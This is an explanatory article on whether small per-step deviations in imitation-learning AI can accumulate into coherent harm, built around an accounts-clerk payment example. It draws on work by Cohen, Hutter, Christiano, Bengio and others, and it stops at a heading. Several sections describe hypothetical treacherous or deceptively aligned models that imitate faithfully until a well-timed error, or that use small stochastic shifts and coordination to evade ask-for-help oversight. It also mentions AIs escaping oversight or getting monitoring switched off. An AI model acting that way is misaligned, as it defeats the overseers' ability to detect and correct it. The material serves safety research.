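# Whether scattered per-step deviations can add up to coherent harmful behavior

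## Imitators, deviations and what counts as coherent harm

In imitation learning, developers train an AI system to copy a person or a program. They collect records of what the original did in many situations and train the system to predict what the original would do next. The system then acts on its predictions. Language models begin this way, as predictors of human text. No copy is exact, so at almost every step the system is slightly more or less likely than the original to take a given action. AI safety researchers disagree about whether these small differences, scattered over a long series of actions, can add up to serious harm.

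Suppose a firm wants software to answer its email and handle its payments as its accounts clerk would. The clerk is the demonstrator, the person whose behavior the firm wants to copy. The software, which learns from her files, is the imitator. Each choice the imitator makes is a step, which can be a whole action, such as releasing a payment, or a single token, the word or part of a word that a language model produces at a time. Between steps, the imitator receives observations, such as new mail, a bank's confirmation or a supplier's complaint. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps and observations in one run, which might last a working week.

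Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat both the demonstrator and the imitator as policies, which are rules that give a probability to every available action based on everything that has happened so far. Probabilities are needed because the clerk may answer the same message with a phone call one day and a written reply the next. The paper uses a similar example, in which a sales representative writes to potential clients. Nobody can restart a client relationship after an error, so one mistake may change everything that follows.

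In behavior cloning, the simplest training method, the developer shows the model the clerk's records up to some step and adjusts it to give more probability to what she did next. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) points out that this method, with a logarithmic penalty for wrong predictions, is also the basis of language modeling. Finished products usually go through a further stage of training, so the word "imitator" fits the base model better than the product. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the leading language models of the time as trained on rewards while being held close to a purely predictive base model.

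### Measuring the difference at one step

A regular supplier sends an invoice with a new bank account number. The clerk would hold the invoice and telephone the supplier with probability 0.99, and pay it with probability 0.01. The assistant would hold it with probability 0.95 and pay it with probability 0.05. The per-step deviation is the difference between these two sets of probabilities, given the same history. It usually doesn't show in their actions, because both hold the invoice most of the time.

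The standard measure of such a gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two distributions P and Q over the same actions it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. Putting the assistant first gives 0.95 ln(0.95/0.99) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.01), or about 0.041 nats. Suppose an auditor sees only the decisions and has to work out whether the clerk or the assistant made them. If the assistant did, each such invoice supplies on average 0.041 nats of evidence for the assistant, so the auditor needs about 24 of them to gather one nat, which multiplies the odds by roughly 2.7. A single decision can still favor the clerk, as a held invoice slightly does, but the average evidence never favors the clerk when the assistant made the decisions. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) make the same observation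 about text in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*. The log ratio for one sampled string may be negative, but the divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

The divergence depends on which distribution comes first. With the clerk first, the same four probabilities give about 0.025 nats instead of 0.041. The gap can be far wider. If the clerk would never pay such an invoice and the assistant still pays 5 times in 100, the clerk-first divergence is 0.051 nats and the assistant-first divergence is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use a two-outcome example of this form to argue that training can normally be relied on to shrink only the demonstrator-first divergence, because the records come from the demonstrator. That divergence can be small even if the imitator assigns some probability to things the demonstrator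 would never do. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda bound the imitator-first divergence for their own algorithm, because a bound in that order rules out events that only the imitator would cause.

### Why the difference does not vanish

The average logarithmic penalty in training is the sum of the demonstrator's own unpredictability, called entropy, and the demonstrator-first KL divergence. For the invoice, the penalty is about 0.081 nats, of which 0.056 is the clerk's entropy and 0.025 is the assistant's deviation. Training cannot change the entropy. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) explains that, for text, a successfully trained model's penalty approaches the entropy of its data from above.

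Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws*, trace the remaining part to two sources. The model has seen too little data to pin down the right probabilities, and because it is finite, it may be unable to represent them. In their worked example, a network of limited width learns from data generated by an infinitely wide one. Their bound on the error from limited data falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of examples, while their bound on the error from limited width falls only as the learner gets wider. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reports measurements that fit this pattern. Across several domains, including images and video, the reducible part of the loss, which approximates the KL divergence, follows a power law in computing power. This means that each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same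 fraction of the reducible loss but never brings it to zero.

The remainder need not be spread evenly. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues show that in a situation unlike anything in its records, an imitator that reasons soundly from limited evidence must keep meaningful probability on actions the demonstrator would never take. The assistant is therefore likely to match the clerk more closely on routine reminders than on the first invoice that asks for payment in a cryptocurrency. Letting the imitator ask for help reduces the problem. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's imitator hands the choice back to the demonstrator when its leading models disagree, and they prove that it converges on the demonstrator while asking less and less often. The proof assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidates the imitator considers, and they concede that in practice a computational model of a demonstrator will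 always differ from the real one.

Missing information causes a different problem. Suppose the supplier phoned the clerk this morning to say that it had changed banks, but the assistant can see only the inbox. Majumdar (2026) proves in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* that no model of any size can overcome the limit these gaps in its input impose, although looking things up in other records can fill some of them. Per-step deviation doesn't measure this problem, because the clerk's probabilities given the inbox alone are an average over mornings with and without a call. An assistant could match that average exactly, with a KL divergence of zero, and still pay on the wrong mornings.

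### From steps to trajectories

Per-step divergences combine by a simple rule. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product of factors: the policy's probability for the first action, the environment's probability for the observation that follows, the policy's probability for the second action, and so on. Divide the trajectory's probability under one policy by its probability under the other, and the environment's factors cancel, provided the environment is the same for both. The logarithm turns what remains into a sum, one term per step. Averaging over the trajectories that the first-named policy produces gives the chain rule:

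$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big],$$

where P and Q are the distributions over whole trajectories, p and q are the two policies, and $h_t$ is the history before step t. The right-hand side is the total divergence. The rule also makes the quantity measurable. Nobody can sum over every possible text, but Amini and colleagues sample texts from one model, compute the divergence at each token exactly, and add up the results. Their estimate is right on average and never noisier than the usual one, which scores only the tokens that happened to come up.

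The proviso about the environment matters. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call a setting fair when the effect of an action does not depend on who chose it. If fraudsters learn that software now reads the firm's mail and send more forged invoices than they sent the clerk, the setting is no longer fair, and the week can turn out differently even if the assistant copies her perfectly.

In an invented but plausible example, an assistant that diverges from the clerk by 0.001 nats per token and writes 100,000 tokens a week accumulates a total divergence of 100 nats, more than enough for an auditor to tell the two apart. Nearly all of this could come from greetings and punctuation. The suspicious invoice might turn up in one week out of a hundred, so its 0.041 nats would add about 0.0004 to the average weekly total, less than one ordinary token does. Total divergence measures how distinguishable the two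 policies are, not what the differences are about. It does limit how much likelier a harmful event can become, but finding those limits takes a separate calculation.

### Harm, coherent harm and intention

Suppose the assistant pays a forged invoice and the firm loses the money. A single mistake caused this harm, and it did not require a deviation, because the clerk the assistant imitates would herself have paid the invoice one time in a hundred.

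Harmful behavior is coherent when many steps work toward the same end. For example, the assistant accepts the new account number, skips the confirming call, splits the sum into amounts too small to need a second signature, and writes a reassuring reply when the supplier asks where its money is. Each step makes the loss more likely or harder to reverse.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses "coherent" in a related but different sense. It tests a model on the same task many times and splits the model's error into bias, which repeats from run to run, and variance, which changes. The share due to variance is called error-incoherence. When bias dominates, failures look like steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and when variance dominates, they look more like industrial accidents. This measure compares separate runs, whereas coherent harm in the email case concerns the steps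 within one run. An assistant that misread the same decimal comma every time would score as highly consistent on this measure, even though it took no series of steps toward any goal.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose a test for intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good for the agent. For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would have had no reason to light the fire if the insurer had been certain to pay anyway, so he intended the payout. He would still have lit it if the car had been certain to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car. Similarly, if the fraudster were certain to get the money even when the assistant held the forged invoice,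 an assistant that paid in order to enrich the fraudster would have no reason to prefer paying it, while one that paid because payment usually follows an invoice would still pay. The behavioral version of the test assumes a system that reliably adjusts its actions to get more of what it is after, and a pure imitator fits that description poorly.

A harmful outcome needs neither coherence nor intention. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, draws much the same distinction. It classes harm as a mistake when a short sequence of outputs directly causes it and the system did not know it would follow, as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. It reserves "misalignment" for harm that a system causes knowingly, against its developer's intent. Coherent harm does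 not need intention either. If the clerk's files happened to over-represent weeks when the firm was rushing to pay its suppliers, the assistant could lean toward payment at every turn without anything in it aiming at the loss. Intention can also fail to produce any harm, for instance because the bank blocks the transfer.

### Undirected deviation, directed deviation and decisive steps

Whether a deviation is directed depends on the outcome in question. Suppose the outcome is that the firm's money ends up in a fraudster's account. The assistant writes "Kind regards" more often than the clerk did, but this deviation is undirected because the closing phrase doesn't affect where the money goes. The assistant is also two percentage points more likely than the clerk to take a supplier's explanation on trust at each of several dozen points in a month's correspondence. This deviation is directed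 because it consistently favors actions that make the loss more likely, whether or not anything intends that result.

Decisive steps come from the situation, so the clerk would face them too. For example, a message that appears to come from a supplier might ask for 480,000 euros to be sent to a new account by noon. Releasing the payment would make the loss nearly certain, and holding it would make the loss unlikely. A deviation of a few percentage points in the probability of releasing the payment changes the probability of the loss by almost as much, while the same deviation in the choice of a greeting has no effect on it.

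The question is whether an imitator whose deviations are small at almost every step can still do serious harm, and whether that harm could be coherent behavior. One view is that serious harm takes many deviations in the same direction, which scattered errors rarely produce. Cohen and Hutter (2025) similarly argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an imitator which seized control over humanity and let it die out would be an extremely poor imitation of any human and easy to tell from one. The other view is that a single badly placed step can be enough, or that small deviations can share a direction, compound, or combine by accident.

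## The case that serious harm needs many deviations in one direction

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would accept human extinction. They therefore think an imitator that gained such control and accepted extinction would be a very poor copy of a human, while training pushes imitators toward being indistinguishable from the people in their records. They conclude that an advanced imitator would very likely not cause extinction, and that anyone who disagrees should explain carefully how training could miss its target so badly.

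They then answer six such accounts. Most involve a goal-seeking planner that arises inside the imitator and takes over its behavior. In one that doesn't, an imitator of human writing might treat its situation as the opening of a story about a machine that conquers the world, and carry the story to its end. Cohen and Hutter reply that a person writing such a story doesn't know how to conquer the world. The writer can outline a conquest, but the text wouldn't bring one about even if someone connected it to the internet.

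That reply depends on what people are able to do, and the main argument partly does too. Perhaps nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody could. If so, we can learn little from history about what a person with far greater powers, or a good imitation of that person, would do. The argument is stronger for extinction, because many people have wanted to rule but very few want everyone dead, including their own families.

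An imitator might also gain abilities that its demonstrators lacked. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out that developers train language models on the writing of vast numbers of people, give them tools, and can run many copies that exchange information faster than humans can. They also warn that people are agents with goals, some of them malicious, and that a prompt can lead a model to imitate the wrong sort of person. Cohen's paper with Hutter is more reassuring about imitators, although it claims only that the risk of extinction from them is small.

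### From extinction to harm in general

Cohen and Hutter write about extinction. The broader claim that serious harm needs sustained, directed deviation is a reconstruction that applies their reasoning to the steps of a trajectory. They do not make that claim themselves or discuss small errors at individual steps.

The argument is that taking control of humanity would be a long project made up largely of ordinary acts, such as renting servers, writing persuasive messages and moving money. No person has ever carried out enough of them to succeed. At many points, the demonstrator would ask a colleague, lose interest or refuse to go on. To continue, an imitator would have to deviate from the demonstrator at many of those points, each time in a way that advanced the project. Undirected errors are unlikely to do that, because a random error halfway through is far more likely to produce a garbled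 message or a duplicate order than the one act needed next.

Cohen and Hutter argue that a certain outcome would be unlike anything a human has done. The reconstruction adds a premise they didn't need, that such an outcome can only come from many unusual steps. That premise is open to doubt, because a single act that no demonstrator would take might be enough.

### The odds of completing a plan by accident

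A simple calculation shows why the view is attractive. Suppose the imitator takes an action that the demonstrator would not have taken at 1% of the steps in a 1,000-step run, and one in a thousand of these deviations is the action that a given stage of a harmful plan requires. The chance that a particular step supplies the action for that stage is then 0.01 × 0.001, or $10^{-5}$.

If the plan has five different stages that must occur in order, there are about 8 trillion ways to choose the five steps at which they occur. Each choice has probability $(10^{-5})^5$, so the chance of completing the plan is about

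$$\binom{1000}{5}\times(10^{-5})^5\approx 8\times10^{-13}.$$

If one such step is enough, the chance is about 1%, or about 12 billion times higher. The table also gives the cases in between and the number of accidents expected in a billion runs of the system.

| Accidental stages needed | Chance in one run | Expected cases in a billion runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1\times10^{-2}$ | 10 million |
| 2 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 50,000 |
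| 3 | $1.7\times10^{-7}$ | 170 |
| 4 | $4\times10^{-10}$ | 0.4 |
| 5 | $8\times10^{-13}$ | 0.0008 |

At a billion runs a day, a five-stage accident would happen about once every three years.

These figures assume that the deviations are independent. They may not be, because one mistake can change everything that follows, as in the sales example from Cohen and colleagues. If the first stage still has a 1% chance of happening by accident, but completing each stage gives the next a 50% chance, the chance of completing all five is 0.01 × (1/2)⁴, or about 6 in 10,000.

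The figures also assume that deviations rarely help the plan. If one deviation in ten supplied the stage needed next, instead of one in a thousand, the chance of completing five stages would rise to about 0.4%. Finding out whether real models' errors lean in one direction takes measurement, such as Hägele and colleagues' work on errors that repeat from run to run. Making the run a hundred times longer has the same effect as making helpful deviations a hundred times more common. The email assistant that writes 100,000 tokens a week would have a run that long if each token counted as a step.

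The calculation covers a single plan chosen in advance, although many plans could do harm and the stages of a plan might not need a fixed order. Allowing for either change alone still leaves accidental completion very improbable. With a million five-stage plans, each as unlikely as the first, the chance of completing at least one would be below 1 in a million. Letting the five stages of one plan occur in any order multiplies its chance by 120, to about 1 in 10 billion.

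Correction lowers the probability further. If the firm's checks undo any plan that is not complete within 100 steps of its first stage, all five deviations must occur within those 100 steps, and the chance drops to about $3.5\times10^{-16}$.

The possibility that ordinary steps contribute to harm is harder to dismiss. The clerk already updates account details, pays invoices and writes reassuring replies to suppliers. If three of the five stages of a fraud are part of her normal work, only two have to happen by accident, and the chance rises from $8\times10^{-13}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$, or 50,000 cases in a billion runs. The chance of harm therefore depends on how many rare acts a plan needs beyond what the demonstrator does anyway, and for many harms that number may be small.

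### Errors that spoil plans

A related claim is that errors should also hinder a system that already has a harmful plan, as they would in any other long piece of work. If all 1,000 steps have to go right and each goes wrong 1% of the time, the plan succeeds about 4 times in 100,000. This assumes that any error ruins the plan, but many errors do no lasting damage. If only one error in ten ruins it, the plan succeeds about 37% of the time, and more often if the system notices and repairs its own mistakes.

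The blog post *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (titotal, 2024) applies a similar idea to a population of AI systems. It is named after a video-game player who charges into battle before his team is ready. In the post's simplest simulation, a thousand hostile AIs each secretly prepare to defeat humanity. Success takes about ten years of preparation, but each AI has to guess this figure, and the guesses average ten years, with a standard deviation of two. The AI with the lowest guess attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, so it probably fails and alerts everyone. With only three hostile AIs, the first attack has a decent chance of coming late enough to succeed.

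The post describes itself as speculation and its simulations as illustrative. The result reverses in one variant, where the preparation needed falls from 100 years to one year over half a century of new releases and the systems get better at judging when to attack. A capable late system can then strike before the overconfident early ones do. The simulations include no imitators and no errors at individual steps. Every AI is hostile from the start, and its only error is misjudging when to attack.

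The post therefore gives at best indirect support to the idea that scattered errors are safe. It offers a reason to expect a faulty system to fail visibly before a competent one succeeds, but a failed attempt can itself do serious harm. In one of the post's scenarios, an AI meant to design perfumes makes a virus that falls short of its intended effect but still kills several thousand people. In another, a well-meaning logistics system starts a pandemic without any plan to do so, through the single error of mistaking a package of smallpox for a food laboratory's smell-testing sample.

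### The Scientist AI argument

The closest formal version of the view comes from work on the Scientist AI, a proposed system that would estimate how likely statements are to be true and would have no goals. It would treat a text as evidence that somebody made a claim and separately estimate whether the claim is true, whereas a language model learns to imitate the author by continuing the text as they would.

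In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) ask how likely training is to produce a dangerous version of the predictor they propose. The predictor also serves as a guardrail: before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates how much the release would raise the odds of a specified harm, and the system withholds the answer if the increase is too large. A predictor can therefore cause that harm only by underestimating the increase. For the harms they consider, it would have to underestimate on many queries, or by a very large amount.

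Their argument sorts all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, the training penalty for being wrong. Predictors in the same band are about equally inaccurate, but they are wrong about different things. Let $R_{\text{shell}}$ be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let $C_{\text{bad}}$ be the most by which training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every point in training,

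$$\Pr(\text{the predictor is dangerous})\le C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

The dangerous share in each band is at most the product of the two factors, so the average share across bands is too. The hard part is showing that both factors are small.

Bengio and colleagues give a counting argument for $R_{\text{shell}}$ similar to the one above. In their example, a predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and the harm is severe damage to 100 initially healthy users. If this takes 100 wrongly approved replies per user, it requires 10,000 errors in all. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$. They present this only as an illustration of scale, and their theorem does not assume independence.

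Independence is even harder to accept here than in the five-stage example, where the chance concerned what one system does in one run. Here it concerns which predictor training produces, and a trained predictor keeps its blind spots. A predictor that fails to recognize a slow form of manipulation in one conversation will probably miss it in the next. If a single blind spot accounted for all 10,000 errors, the dangerous share would be 1%. The paper's appendix acknowledges, more generally, that the bound weakens if harmful errors lie along directions in which predictors can vary a great deal without changing their loss.

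The case for a small $C_{\text{bad}}$ is that training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Bengio and colleagues express this as a symmetry, which they illustrate with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, influenced by the predictor's published forecast. Under the symmetry, if the predictor pushes the number one way at 5, it must push it equally in the other direction at −5. Such a predictor could steer the number toward zero, but not toward 10 from every starting point. They apply the symmetry to the training process instead of requiring it of every predictor, because an imperfect predictor can break it through lopsided errors, which are directed deviations. Training that ignores consequences removes one cause of these deviations, but gaps in the data could still produce them.

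Nobody can currently calculate either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues describe the rarity of dangerous predictors as a conjecture that nobody has yet formally established for specific scenarios. They propose searching narrow loss bands for such predictors. Finding many would refute the conjecture, but a search that found none would not establish it.

The earlier Scientist AI paper (Bengio et al., 2025) gives two further reasons to expect no hidden plan. First, the system would answer each query as a fresh instance with no memory of earlier ones, so it could not carry a plan from one answer to the next unless the queries themselves contained enough clues. An ordinary imitator lacks this protection because its earlier actions influence its later ones. Second, the design favors short explanations of the data, and an explanation that includes a hidden agenda is longer. Each extra bit halves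 an explanation's starting probability, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

### Which harms and which systems the view covers

The view is strongest for projects such as seizing control of a country or escaping human oversight. These take many stages, people resist them, and few of the necessary acts are part of anyone's ordinary work. The examples from Bengio and colleagues are of this kind. They include a system that copies itself to an outside server or persuades its operators to turn off monitoring.

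The case is weakest for harms that take one act. The assistant that receives the forged request for 480,000 euros can cause the loss by releasing one payment, so the loss belongs in the first row of the table. Bengio and colleagues exclude harms that a single mistaken prediction is likely to cause and harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. Their theorem therefore cannot show that serious harm needs coordinated errors, because it covers only harms they chose for needing many errors or very large ones.

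Harms that build up gradually fall in between. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases, each acceptable on its own, could add up to a large risk, even with a perfectly honest predictor. Suppose the guardrail allows any answer that multiplies the odds of harm by less than 1.01. If the effects compounded, a thousand answers just under that limit would multiply the odds by about 20,000. The paper must separately assume that the total stays within bounds.

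Cohen and Hutter also limit their exemption to imitators. They want regulators to restrict the spread of reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible. Rewarding a system for outcomes pushes its deviations in a common direction, toward whatever earns the reward, so the odds for scattered errors no longer apply.

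Developers have trained many finished products further on rewards, so these products are not pure imitators. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping such a product close to its predictive base model is an unreliable safeguard. Cohen and Hutter's exemption would cover the base model, but the product would need its own safety argument.

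## The case that one step, or many small ones, can be enough

An imitator whose errors fall at random is very unlikely to complete a five-stage plan by accident, but that does not rule out harm from a single error at the worst possible moment.

### One well-timed error

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described in 2016 how such an error could arise. As Cohen and Hutter restate his argument, a good predictor of human behavior has to consider many explanations of its data. One is that the data come from people on Earth. Another is that intelligent beings in some other world produce the data, hoping that somebody is running a predictor that will come to rely on them. These beings would reproduce human behavior faithfully until a false output would benefit them most, for instance by causing people to build an AI that serves the beings' interests. A predictor that gave this explanation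 enough weight would pass the false output on.

According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers this possible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter think the explanation is too complicated for a predictor to give it much weight. To reproduce the records of a clerk on Earth, the beings must pick her out from all the worlds and places they might imitate, which is as hard for them as it is for the predictor. A predictor could leave out the beings, keep the range of worlds worth imitating, and have a simpler explanation that fits the data equally well. They add that if the version with the beings were simpler, people should believe it about their own lives too.

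The worry remains even without the beings. Suppose one description of the clerk is accurate, and another is identical except that in it she pays any invoice above 400,000 euros. If her files contain no invoice that large, both descriptions fit them equally. Training can then favor the accurate one only through a general preference, such as one for simpler descriptions.

In 2019, Evan Hubinger and his co-authors raised a similar possibility, which they called deceptive alignment. A goal-seeking part of a neural network imitates well during training so that training leaves it unchanged, then pursues its own goal after release. Cohen and Hutter note that the original examples concern systems trained on rewards, and they give two reasons to doubt that imitators would follow the same path. First, the goal-seeking part would need to believe that it exists in a lasting world where its current outputs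 affect what it can do after release, and imitation training gives it little reason to form that belief. Second, it would do nothing useful during training, because it would only approve the output of another part that predicts people. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the goal-seeking part or repurpose it. Cohen and Hutter are less confident in the second reason because it depends on how the network is built.

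### Asking the demonstrator when models disagree

Those replies concern whether training would produce a model that waits for the right moment to act on harmful aims. Michael Cohen (2021), in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, proposed a way to stop such a model. "Inner alignment" means ensuring that training does not produce a system with harmful aims of its own. The post presented the imitator from Cohen and colleagues, which hands a choice back to the demonstrator when its leading models disagree. These models are candidate descriptions of the demonstrator, each weighted by how well it has predicted her so far. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading model assigns to it. These minimums often add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help.

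Suppose an accurate model of the clerk assigns probability 0.99 to holding an invoice and 0.01 to paying it. A treacherous model, which has matched the accurate one until now, assigns probability 1 to paying. The minimums are 0 for holding and 0.01 for paying, so the imitator asks the clerk with probability 0.99. The total chance of payment is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 2%, so the treacherous model has about doubled the risk instead of making the loss certain. If the clerk is asked and holds the invoice, as she nearly always will, her answer refutes the treacherous model, which gave holding a probability of 0.

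In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano asked how many questions the demonstrator would have to answer. His example has N hypotheses about a human, only one of them correct, and a series of N decisions that could each be catastrophic. At one decision, not known in advance, all the wrong hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct one disagrees. At each of the other decisions, a different wrong hypothesis disagrees with all the others, which are right about that decision.

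The table applies this to four hypotheses and four large payments. Each payment can go to account X or account Y, one of which belongs to a fraudster. Hypothesis A is correct, but the imitator has not identified it as such.

| Payment | A | B | C | D | Genuine account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | X | X | X |
| 2 | Y | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 3 | X | Y | Y | Y | X |
| 4 | Y | Y | Y | X | Y |

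At every payment, three hypotheses agree and one disagrees. The imitator cannot tell that the majority is wrong about the third payment, and following the majority would send that money to the fraudster, so it has to ask whenever the hypotheses disagree. Cohen pointed out that the decisions become less alike as the series goes on, because the answers rule out wrong hypotheses. Here, the first three answers rule out B, C and D in turn, so the imitator doesn't need to ask about the fourth payment.

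Even so, each answer may rule out only one hypothesis, so the number of questions can grow in proportion to the number of hypotheses, N. If all the hypotheses start with equal weight, the correct one starts with a weight of 1/N, so the number of questions grows with the inverse of that weight. Christiano expected the correct description of a real person to start with so little weight that asking enough questions might be impractical.

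Cohen agreed with the mathematics but found the example unrealistic, because wrong models usually fail in large groups. He argued that if the imitator first sees a paragraph of text, at least half the models that started with more weight than the correct one would have predicted different text. If every answer eliminated half of those models, about 40 answers would be enough to eliminate a trillion.

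Christiano accepted that this would work for a while, but it would stop working once the remaining rivals were all competent treacherous models, which predict correctly until they choose to err. If a full description takes a trillion bits, he would not be surprised to find that an honest one needs 100 more bits than a treacherous one. Padding the shorter description with meaningless bits would then produce about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, treacherous descriptions that are still simpler than the honest one.

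Cohen's best guess was that an honest model has a shorter description than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to predict what the human would do and also determine when to depart from it, so a model without the second task should be simpler. Christiano replied that part of a program can be more complicated than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

Cohen and Christiano also disagreed about when treacherous models would err. Cohen expected many of them to err at the same especially valuable moments, so that one answer from the demonstrator would eliminate them all. Spreading their errors out would use up the demonstrator's capacity to answer, but he thought no individual model would benefit from contributing to that. Christiano thought a competent model would avoid any moment when the imitator was almost certain to ask. He argued that if there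 were a billion such models and the demonstrator would answer only a billion questions, the harm would be at least as bad as that from the billionth-best opportunity. Cohen replied that the imitator does not have to guess which moments are dangerous, because a plausible model's error itself triggers the question. He also cared about the long-run share of steps that need a question, not the total number.

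Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a rule under which the imitator would ask the human less often. The rule assumes that the human's choices are fully predictable and always between two actions. The imitator acts without asking if the hypotheses favoring one action outweigh those favoring the other by more than ε, an upper limit on the combined starting weight of all malign hypotheses. In that case, the malign hypotheses could not have changed the result. The imitator also acts without asking if all surviving hypotheses agree.

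At first, it asks only when the two sides have nearly equal weight, so each answer removes about half the total weight. Once the total falls to around ε, only about ε/δ hypotheses can remain, and each answer removes at least one. The number of questions is therefore on the order of log(1/ε) + ε/δ. If ε were one in a thousand and δ one in a billion, the first stage would take about 10 questions and the second up to about a million.

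Christiano agreed that this settled how many questions a fully predictable human would face, but he thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was $2^{100}$ or more. He also asked whether waiting for an answer is always safe, since many well-behaved systems might stop to ask at the same time.

Hubinger suggested that treacherous models might coordinate. They could all imitate perfectly until the correct model no longer counted as plausible, then err together, so no disagreement would trigger a question. Cohen replied that the imitator can keep enough models to make losing the correct one very unlikely. He also doubted that the treacherous models would cooperate, because any of them could gain as much by breaking the arrangement.

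Koen Holtman, another participant, showed that the imitator's safety depends heavily on how many models it keeps. Suppose it starts with ten billion equally weighted models and keeps only 10,000. The chance that the correct one is among them is one in a million, and the others could all predict an action that kills the demonstrator. A more cautious setting would keep all ten billion, so the correct model would always be included and its prediction could count against such an action, but the imitator would learn more slowly and ask the demonstrator more often.

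Ordinary language models lack this safeguard. Hubinger pointed out that standard training searches for one good model instead of keeping a ranked collection of plausible ones. Training several networks would not necessarily solve the problem, because networks trained in the same way tend to make the same errors. Vlad Mikulik, another commenter, also raised this concern, and Cohen agreed that they might. Cohen claimed only a theoretical solution, for an ideal reasoner. A developer of an ordinary imitator would therefore need some other safeguard against a well-timed error, or a good argument that training would not produce one.

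### Small shifts toward a preferred outcome

One answer is enough to refute a model that confidently predicts the wrong action, but a slight change in probabilities is much harder to detect. Christiano noted that when the human is unpredictable, treachery can take the form of "small stochastic shifts". In that case, he expected the number of questions in Kosoy's scheme to grow with the square of ε/δ, which would turn the million questions in the example into a trillion.

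Cohen described how a treacherous model might use such shifts. If any obvious error would trigger a question, the model can shift probability between two actions that the demonstrator might really take, favoring the one that better serves its goals.

Suppose the clerk answers a certain kind of message by phone half the time and in writing half the time, but the treacherous model puts the probabilities at 0.4 for phone and 0.6 for writing. If the imitator also keeps an accurate model, it uses the lower probability for each option, 0.4 for phone and 0.5 for writing, and asks the clerk the remaining one time in ten. Counting the clerk's answers, 55% of replies are then in writing, so the safeguard halves the shift from 10 percentage points to 5 but doesn't remove it.

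Each answer from the clerk supplies, on average, about 0.02 nats of evidence against the treacherous model. Reducing that model's odds by a factor of a million would take about 680 answers, spread over 6,800 messages. By then, the model would have turned about 340 phone calls into written replies. A smaller shift would change more replies in total. If the model moved the probabilities by one percentage point instead of ten, its effect on each message would be a tenth as large, but the same reduction in its odds would take about a thousand times as many messages. Over those 6.9 million messages, it would change about 35,000 replies.

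These changes do harm only if they favor a harmful outcome. Suppose the clerk decides 400 times whether to trust a supplier's explanation or investigate it, and each time she is equally likely to do either. The firm suffers a serious loss if more than 230 explanations go unchecked, which has about a 0.1% chance of happening with the clerk. Now suppose an imitator's probabilities are wrong by five percentage points at every decision. If the direction of each error is random, the chance of a serious loss stays at about 0.1%. If every error favors trusting the supplier, the chance rises to about 15%. The KL divergence is about 0.005 nats per decision in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the dangerous imitator from the harmless one.

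Kosoy raised the possibility of harm without a treacherous model. She had suggested assuming that an imitator is safe if it follows some harmless hypothesis at every step, but then called this assumption "cheating", because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. For example, in one hypothesis the clerk accepts new account numbers readily but confirms every large payment by phone. In another, she skips the phone calls but refuses to change account details. In a third, she splits large sums for convenience, but only after making both checks. None of these clerks would complete the fraud, but an imitator that followed a different one at each stage could.

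How likely this is depends on how the imitator combines its hypotheses. Suppose the three hypotheses have equal weight and each permits a different one of the three stages and no other. An imitator that chose a hypothesis afresh at each stage would complete all three with probability 1/27. If it instead treated its own first action as evidence about which clerk it was imitating, it would stick with the first hypothesis and never take the second step. Cohen's imitator would ask at each stage, because at least one plausible hypothesis does not permit the action.

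Kosoy proposed replacing her assumption with the assumption that any dangerous strategy is complicated to describe, even for someone who has a full description of the demonstrator. A simple mistake about the demonstrator would then be unlikely to lead to danger. The new assumption may not hold for the email assistant, since "behave like the clerk, but never make a confirming call" is a short description of a dangerous strategy. A safety argument based on this assumption would have to rule out such simple changes to the demonstrator's behavior.

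### Where a shared direction could come from

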